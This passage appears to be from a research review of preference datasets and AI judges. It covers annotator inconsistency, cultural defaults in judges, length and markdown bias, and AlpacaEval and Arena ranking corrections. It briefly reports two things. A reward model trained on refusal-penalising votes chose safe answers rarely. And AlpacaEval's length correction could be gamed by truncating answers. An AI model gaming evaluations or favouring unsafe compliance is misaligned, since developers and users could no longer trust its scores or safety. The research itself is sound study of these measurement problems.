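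Annotators in Community Alignment differed most on format. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues modelled the annotators' individual effects as a normal distribution to separate real differences from estimation error. For paragraphs, the mean effect was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature.

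Preferences on five features also varied by country, including preferences for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority and for environmentally friendly options. This suggests that some cultural differences show up in everyday conversations. But the published results show only that the differences are statistically significant, not how large they are or which countries prefer what. Movva and colleagues also removed all non-English conversations, which make up most of the dataset. The clearest demographic difference was that annotators with different politics responded differently to cultural or spiritual reflections.

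The differences between datasets were much larger. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Informal language raised a Reddit comment's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, but PRISM's annotators penalised an informal tone most. Visitors to Chatbot Arena shared the Reddit users' preferences.

Some of this comes more from the setting than from the people. The Reddit labels are votes on comments written by other users. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the comment it was paired with. The same person might enjoy a joke on a forum and dislike it in a chatbot's answer about religion.

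Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF also conflict on refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena labels picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where random guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tasks. A developer that combines such datasets without checking them may train its model on contradictory preferences.

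The method also shows how sampling affects what a dataset can measure. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions to start conversations about values, but PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

But asking a model for diverse values can also produce irrelevant answers. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One user asked for help building a website from scratch, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of having an online presence. A reward model trained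 on such labels could learn to penalise answers that stress sustainability even when it is relevant.

### How much of the variation is preference?

People may also give different labels because they have no settled preference. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that many people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often answer differently when asked again months later.

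Some PRISM annotators happened to score nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply to "Hello" on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first case as reflecting no preference. They think the second annotator may have been weighing real considerations, seeing the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

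They found similar inconsistencies in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average, so errors like these matter more than random noise would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

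This figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that filtering improves the verdicts. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove people with a more permissive or more nuanced view of harm. The data are also ratings of prompts, not preferences between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

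Many researchers take the opposite view, that developers should preserve disagreement as a signal. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a study of individual annotators who could choose either answer or call the pair neutral. Ten of their annotators worked on both a helpfulness task and a harmlessness task, and those who often chose neutral on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). The sample is small, but random clicking would not produce a habit that carries over between tasks.

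Disagreement between annotators can reflect both noise and real differences, and asking people the same question twice can help separate the two. Suppose annotators change their verdict on 20% of pairs when asked again. Two people with identical preferences and the same inconsistency would also disagree with each other on about 20% of pairs. If two annotators disagree on 35%, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest a difference between them. Developers can't make this calculation for most preference datasets, because the same person rarely labels the same pair twice.

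Annotators may interpret the same instruction differently, and repeating questions would not always reveal this, because each annotator may apply their own interpretation consistently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would remove some of this disagreement even if nobody's values changed.

### Whose culture does an AI judge reflect?

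An AI judge might fail to recognise a good answer because it doesn't know the culture the answer comes from. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,191 riddles by native speakers from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. One German riddle is to name "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate", a name for 9 November, which Germans write with the day first.

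Native speakers scored answers from 28 model configurations, and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored many of the same answers. On about 4,000 answers that two native speakers had labelled, the two people agreed on which answers were correct with a kappa of 0.80, and each judge agreed with each person about as closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.81.

But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They rejected 25–29% of answers that native speakers had marked as valid alternatives to the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers marked simply as correct. They also both accepted 9.0% of the answers that native speakers had rejected from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model. A judge that lacks local knowledge may rely on the expected answer and on how plausible an alternative sounds.

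Some of the rejected alternatives may be doubtful, since native speakers often disagreed about how to classify correct answers. Agreement between judges and people also varied by language, from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. But the two native speakers of Ukrainian had a kappa of only 0.59 with each other, so a low kappa for a judge doesn't always mean that it is wrong about the culture.

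Nguyen and colleagues measured correctness, but a judge of preferences also needs a sense of what is appropriate. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about this in *The Culture Within*. They asked three open-weight models for advice on 9,261 social situations based on documented norms from 75 countries. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the expected advice is to open it later.

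When the prompt did not name a country, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. The models were giving advice rather than judging answers, but a judge with the same defaults would tend to favour answers that suit English speakers unless its prompt includes the user's country.

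Adding cultural information to a prompt can make a model's advice worse if the information is false. When Arif and colleagues named a country but stated the opposite of its real norm, only 16–43% of the models' advice fitted the real norm, a lower share than with no cultural information. The models often still encoded the real norm. In two of them, blocking the false statement inside the network raised the share to roughly the level seen when the prompt named only the country. Training on examples with false norms raised it to 85–93%, including for countries absent from the training data.

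### What the proposed corrections achieved

Recruiting more widely is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and the dataset still covers only five countries. PLURAL avoids hiring annotators by using the Integrated Values Survey, which has representative samples from 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They used language models to turn each respondent's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, but the respondents never saw them.

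Agarwal and colleagues tested how much cultural information from the original survey answers survived in the synthetic preferences for people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified a person's country 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. The country differences are much clearer here than in Zhang and colleagues' survey, probably because the questions concern values directly. The language models' input also included each person's demographic profile, so some of the 78.0% accuracy may come from the models' assumptions about a country.

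They then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. To test these versions, they used GLOBE, an older study of cultural values among middle managers, and had GPT-5 Mini score the models' answers on GLOBE's nine dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from a country's GLOBE profile by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model where the user was from reduced it by at most 6.3%. Training on Community Alignment's labels gave a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil, the only two of the five countries it covers.

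Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from the trained and original models and said which was more typical of their country's values. The probability that they chose the trained model was 66% overall, 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but Brazil's 58% was not clearly above chance. These figures probably overstate the difference a user would see, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores were furthest apart. The evaluators also judged which answer was more typical of their country, which may not be the answer its people would prefer from a chatbot.

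The country-specific models also remained much more alike than the countries are, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Models trained to imitate the preferred replies, instead of learning from the pairs, preserved 30%, so the data contained more cultural variation than the usual training method could transfer.

Matching a country's values can also conflict with a developer's other aims. PLURAL includes survey respondents' views even when the respondents believe men have a stronger right to jobs than women. The trained models changed little on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may be the reason.

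Keeping each annotator's labels separate makes it possible to adapt to individuals. Movva and colleagues tried this with one of 32 features, the preference for paragraphs or lists, because adjusting it seemed unlikely to create an echo chamber. They used up to 16 of a person's conversations to estimate how strongly that person cared about format. Adjusting this one feature gave a small but reliable improvement in predicting the person's other choices, up to 1.1% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks the preferred answer first.

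He and colleagues instead showed AI judges examples of one person's past choices. They collected 4,200 judgments on HH-RLHF conversations from 32 trained annotators, who also explained their reasoning while watching a replay of their work. The judges received one to eight examples, sometimes with the person's reasons or a record of their clicks and reading times, and predicted whether that person would choose response A, response B or neutral.

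Averaged over all the combinations tested, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. Examples from the person whose preferences were being predicted worked 2.8 and 4.4 points better than examples from someone else, so the judges were learning something about individuals. People's reasons for their choices helped most, while records of clicks and reading times often made predictions worse.

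The best overall setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with reasons. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. These gains may shrink on new data, since the researchers chose this setup after comparing 64. In general, the personalised judges did not do significantly better than a rule that always predicts the label a person uses most often.

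## Length and formatting: AI judges compared with people

People and AI judges both tend to choose longer answers, so the useful test of an AI judge is whether it favours them more than people do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people.

### GPT-4 against human choices

Saito and colleagues first tested GPT-4 as a judge without using human labels. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts: a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once in each order. A pair counted as a draw unless GPT-4 picked the same winner both times.

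GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large. Vicuna's longer answers may have been better, so this result alone does not show a bias. The researchers chose creative prompts partly because answers to other kinds of prompt varied too little in length, so the result may not carry over to factual questions.

The second experiment used pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, where a person had already chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 usually agreed with the person when they had chosen the longer reply, but often picked the longer reply even when they had chosen the shorter one.

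To measure this, the researchers started from equal opportunity, a criterion from research on fairness in machine learning. Number the two answers 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be the answer the person chose, $Y'$ the answer the judge chose, and $S$ the longer answer. Equal opportunity then requires that

$$P(Y'=0 \mid S=0,\, Y=0) = P(Y'=0 \mid S=1,\, Y=0)$$

In words, among the pairs where the person chose answer 0, the judge should agree just as often when answer 0 is the longer one as when it is the shorter one. This covers only half the cases, so Saito and colleagues based their score on a broader version that treats both answers alike. It is the difference between two error rates, where an error means disagreeing with the person:

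$$\text{verbosity bias} = P(Y' \neq Y \mid S \neq Y) - P(Y' \neq Y \mid S = Y)$$

The first term is the judge's error rate when the person chose the shorter answer, and the second is its error rate when the person chose the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and a judge whose error rate is the same in both cases scores 0. A negative score means the judge favours shorter answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

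Here is an invented example with a score close to GPT-4's. A person labels 1,000 pairs and chooses the longer answer in 600 of them. An AI judge and a second person then label the same pairs:

| | Disagrees where the first person chose longer (600 pairs) | Disagrees where the first person chose shorter (400 pairs) | Score | Longer answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 90 (15%) | 200 (50%) | 0.35 | 710 |
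| Second person | 150 (25%) | 150 (37.5%) | 0.125 | 600 |

The AI judge chooses the longer answer more often than the first person does, which gives it a positive score. But the second person also has a positive score, despite choosing the longer answer exactly as often as the first. This is because the first person chose fewer short answers than long ones, so the same number of disagreements is a larger share of the short choices. Zero is therefore too strict a standard when the human labels are noisy and favour longer answers. This effect probably accounts for part of GPT-4's score of 0.328. To account for all of it with 70% agreement, people would have to choose the longer answer in about 72% of pairs, a much stronger preference than in the example.

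Another limitation of the score is that it records which answer is longer but not by how much. A judge could favour slightly longer answers, reject much longer ones and still score close to zero. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also plotting agreement with people against the difference in length.

The people who labelled HH-RLHF also favoured longer replies, so if their choices are the standard, an AI judge shows verbosity bias only to the extent that it favours length more than they did. Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned this preference from human data in which longer answers usually won, but they did not test this. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on the HH-RLHF labels and found that features such as length had weak effects on their own and mattered more in combination.

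### When the longer answer deserves to win

Saito and colleagues note that a labeller ought to take length into account, unlike attributes such as race or gender, which fairness criteria usually protect. A longer answer may be more complete or merely wordier.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these possibilities. They start from a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a reference answer. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on two things:

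$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers the qualities that make an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and not toxic. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is, given the instruction.

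They tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each instruction, then further answers under special prompts. The same model judged each special answer against the ordinary one, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

When GPT-4 judged an ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, the answer's win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, although their information mass was about the same. Detailed, relevant answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore rewarded extra relevant material and penalised repetition and digression, rather than judging by length alone.

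This fits an older test from the MT-Bench paper, described by Saito and colleagues, which lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-4 preferred the repetitive list less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred it more than 90% of the time. A judge can pass that test and still favour length in ordinary conversations, where the longer reply usually contains something extra.

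Hu and colleagues' two components are hard to separate completely. Asking for more detail may also make an answer more accurate or better reasoned, which would count as desirability. Conditional entropy does not distinguish a useful fact from a useless one. The main experiments show what GPT-4 rewards, which may not be what people want. In one of the researchers' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a discussion of several hundred words, while people preferred a more concise answer.

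The effect is large enough to matter for rankings. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70%. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15% to 30%, though neither model had become more capable.

### Where people stop wanting more

People's preference for longer answers seems to have a limit. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset with labels from 29 professional annotators and GPT-4o. Both the annotators and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but the annotators tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large.

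Wen and colleagues describe these preferences as not very pronounced, and the average answer lengths in their data support this for the human annotators. In the training data labelled by people, preferred answers averaged 440 characters and rejected ones 433, a difference of 2%. In the training data labelled by GPT-4o, the averages were 458 and 394, a difference of 16%. In a separate benchmark labelled only by people, preferred answers were 2–4% shorter than rejected ones.

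The comparison is rough, because people and GPT-4o labelled different prompts in the training data. But GPT-4o was instructed not to let length affect its verdict, and this evidently did not remove the pattern. Some of the 16% may also reflect cases where the longer answer was better.

If annotators begin to prefer shorter responses past a certain length but GPT-4o's labels never show the same shift, a reward model trained on those labels is unlikely to learn it. The model could keep rewarding additions well past the point where human readers would prefer a shorter response.

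### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik also tested how length affects the five judges that had shown almost no position bias on identical answers. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since the extra words were mostly filler, Soumik expected an unbiased judge to call a tie. The length-bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

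A judge that favours the longer answer in these pairs might still recognise when length is useful. To test this, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at the end of a sentence. The full answer is more complete than the shortened one, so a good judge should choose it.

| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer, padded pairs | Chose the complete answer, truncated pairs |
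|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncated pairs would prove little on their own, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get them all right. Combined with the padded pairs, they show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were responding to more than length, since both chose complete answers almost every time but did not favour padded ones. Llama and the two Gemini models also recognised complete answers, but also gave credit for filler.

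The samples are small. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two. Llama's +0.44 is a net difference of 22 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance. The padded pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the base answer.

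The scores depend on the prompt, too. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's lean went from −0.04 to +0.26.

An earlier version of Soumik's paper reported that all five judges preferred concise answers, but it had scored verdicts by an answer's position instead of its length. The scores above come from the revised paper, which corrects the calculation and finds no general preference for concise answers. However, the revised paper's list of main claims still says that all the models prefer them.

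### Judges released in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, concluded that length bias had largely faded as a practical concern. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

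This may not show an absence of bias. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured longer answers in Soumik's padded pairs, but Norman and colleagues found correlations of only 0.0011, 0.0025 and 0.0009 for them. The two tests use different material, and a bias that appears when content is nearly equal may disappear when answers differ greatly in quality. As with the MultiPref strengths, a raw correlation also can't separate bias from quality, so a judge with no correlation may be undervaluing longer answers that deserve to win.

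The values are also surprisingly close to zero. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 even if length had no effect. The judges all compared the same answers, so their results are not independent, but it is still odd that all 21 fall within 0.011 of zero. This may be related to how the correlation was calculated. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising because they used a single prompt and a single measure of length.

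Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether changing an answer's length changed the verdict. Their judges included five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They used pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions from CALM, an existing benchmark of judge biases. Both answers in each pair are correct, but one is clearer and more coherent. In 500 pairs, GPT-4-Turbo had written padding for the worse answer.

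CALM pads only the worse answer, so it detects judges that favour padding but not those that penalise it. When the worse answer is padded, a judge that penalises padding becomes more likely to choose the better one, so its verdict stays the same and it looks unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer in 500 pairs.

Judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted this background rate:

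$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed after padding} - \text{share changed on repetition}$$

A judge counted as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this excess was above 5 percentage points. Every prompt told the judges to ignore length, but by this standard all five judges from 2026 were biased when the better answer was the padded one. They penalised padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on the same pairs, favoured it.

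The bias on this test has therefore reversed since GPT-3.5, which favoured longer answers even more strongly than GPT-4 did in Saito and colleagues' data. But calling the new behaviour a bias assumes that padding should not change the verdict. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding can damage both qualities, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human labels for the padded pairs, so it is unknown whether people would have changed their minds as often.

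The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose, and they cost far less to run as judges. Only three of the eight were biased when the padding was on the better answer.

A judge that penalises obvious filler can still overrate an answer that is long, well organised and beside the point. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared AI judges with experts on research reports, surveys and other texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. One user had asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general software syntax, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while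 people scored it 5.87.

In another case, the user asked about a new communication protocol, but most of the 14,000-token answer was about a different protocol with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max gave the answer 8.85, and people gave it 5.37. GPT-4 penalised digressions in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but those answers had been deliberately filled with unrelated details. A report that doesn't answer the question is probably harder to spot when every section is on roughly the right subject.

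Chen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. The researchers also divided each of their six datasets into four groups by text length. Four strong judges were generally less accurate on longer texts in three datasets, but not in the other three, which included one on creative writing.

### Markdown against plain prose

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. Soumik and one volunteer also chose which version they would rather read and use for 30 of the pairs.

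| Labeller | Lean towards markdown, all 50 questions | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people, average | not measured | 57% | 43% |

Ties affect the comparison, because the AI judges could call them and the two people never did. Llama chose markdown in 73% of all pairs but in about 96% of the pairs where it picked a winner, since it called ties on most of the others and hardly ever chose prose. With ties excluded, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, equal to the human average.

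An AI judge that prefers markdown doesn't always prefer longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score for padding and one of the highest for markdown, so developers need to check a judge for both biases.

The preference also depended on the topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference, and GPT-4o leaned clearly towards prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, which would justify part of the judges' preference. Each topic score is based on only ten questions, judged in both orders.

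The human comparison is the weakest part of this evidence. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A third volunteer picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those labels. The annotators also saw formatted headings and bullet points, while a language model receives the raw markdown symbols.

Larger groups of people seem to like structure. The human annotators in MultiPref favoured formatted answers nearly as much as GPT-4-Turbo did, and most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs. Some of that may be a preference for the content that tends to come in lists. Soumik's pairs hold content constant, but two annotators are too few to establish how much people like markdown for its own sake. The gap of 40 percentage points between those two and Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably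 too large to be explained by the choice of annotators, but Llama's gap of 17 points could shrink considerably with a different pair.

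## Correcting rankings and judges for length and formatting

If a judge favours long answers or markdown, a developer can adjust the ranking computed from its verdicts or try to change the verdicts. In 2024 AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, began adjusting their rankings.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval gives a model a set of instructions and compares its answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had also favoured longer answers in previously analysed data.

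Length bias made the AlpacaEval leaderboard easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

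$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models.

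The length term divides the difference in length, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, by its standard deviation $s$, then applies the tanh function. This keeps the result between −1 and 1, so making a very long answer even longer barely changes it. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length.

In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values account for some models doing relatively better or worse on difficult instructions. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

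Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate the average. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

Correcting for length lowered the win rate of Snorkel's version of Mistral, which was trained on preference labels, from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's on average, and the extra length had added roughly 0.22 points to its score on the Bradley–Terry scale. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

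The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena's human rankings. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means an identical order), though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet correct its rankings for length, so they reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. If removing the AI judge's whole length effect still improved the match, the judge probably favoured length much more than the voters did.

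The correction doesn't remove every effect of asking for longer answers. After correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. But for the June 2023 GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Its detailed answers may have been better, or the regression may have missed part of the length effect.

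A developer could also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

### Style and sentiment control in Chatbot Arena

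Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes, which gives each model a score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site, added four features of the answers to this regression: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

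Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so an extra 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the style effects and the models' scores together, and the leaderboard ranks models by the scores alone.

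Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the markdown features. One unit of the normalised length difference would raise an answer's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. In Soumik's tests, formatting affected most AI judges more than length did, but those tests held content constant, unlike Arena's votes.

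Controlling for all four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to an answer's emoji count and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for tone and emojis as well as style moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down in the rankings and Claude 3.7 up.

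Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also uses this technique for biases other than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because the style was familiar. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the regression for the text, vision, search and document rankings has included a term for each of these biases since May 2026.

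Arena has also added rankings that don't depend directly on new votes. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses behaviour such as file downloads and retries. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the site has ranked models with reward models built on its users' preferences. Unless Arena corrects for style during training, these reward models could learn the voters' preference for length. Outsiders can check some of this work because the ranking code and part of the data are public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

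### When a longer answer says more

AlpacaEval's correction and Arena's style control both assume that length has no value of its own. Dubois and colleagues call comparing answers at equal length a simplifying assumption. LMSYS warns that an unmeasured factor, such as written-out reasoning on a hard question, may make an answer both longer and better.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions, and it wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds a useful worked example, which makes its answers longer, and wins 70%. Its overall win rate is 60%.

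A regression without the instruction term can fit these results perfectly by rating the two models as equally strong and assigning 0.85 points to the extra length. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50%, and the model gets no credit for its worked examples.

If the model had added filler instead, and the judge had still preferred the longer answers 70% of the time, the regression would give the same result of 50%, but this time it would be correct. The regression uses only the lengths and the verdicts, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

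AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, so a model whose longer answers are better than its shorter ones can lose credit for that. Arena applies one length effect to all models, so it deducts as much for useful detail as for padding.

Correcting for tone could also penalise a model for doing what the user asked. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them as a joke. Correcting for the side of the screen an answer appears on is less risky, since being on the left can't make an answer better.

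AlpacaEval's correction can be checked against human votes, but Arena's cannot, because it corrects the human votes themselves. A style-controlled ranking estimates how people would vote if the answers were equally long and equally formatted, but the model it ranks highest may not be the one they would rather use. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style more directly.

### Prompts that change the judge's verdict

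Soumik tried to correct the judges instead, comparing four strategies with a plain prompt:

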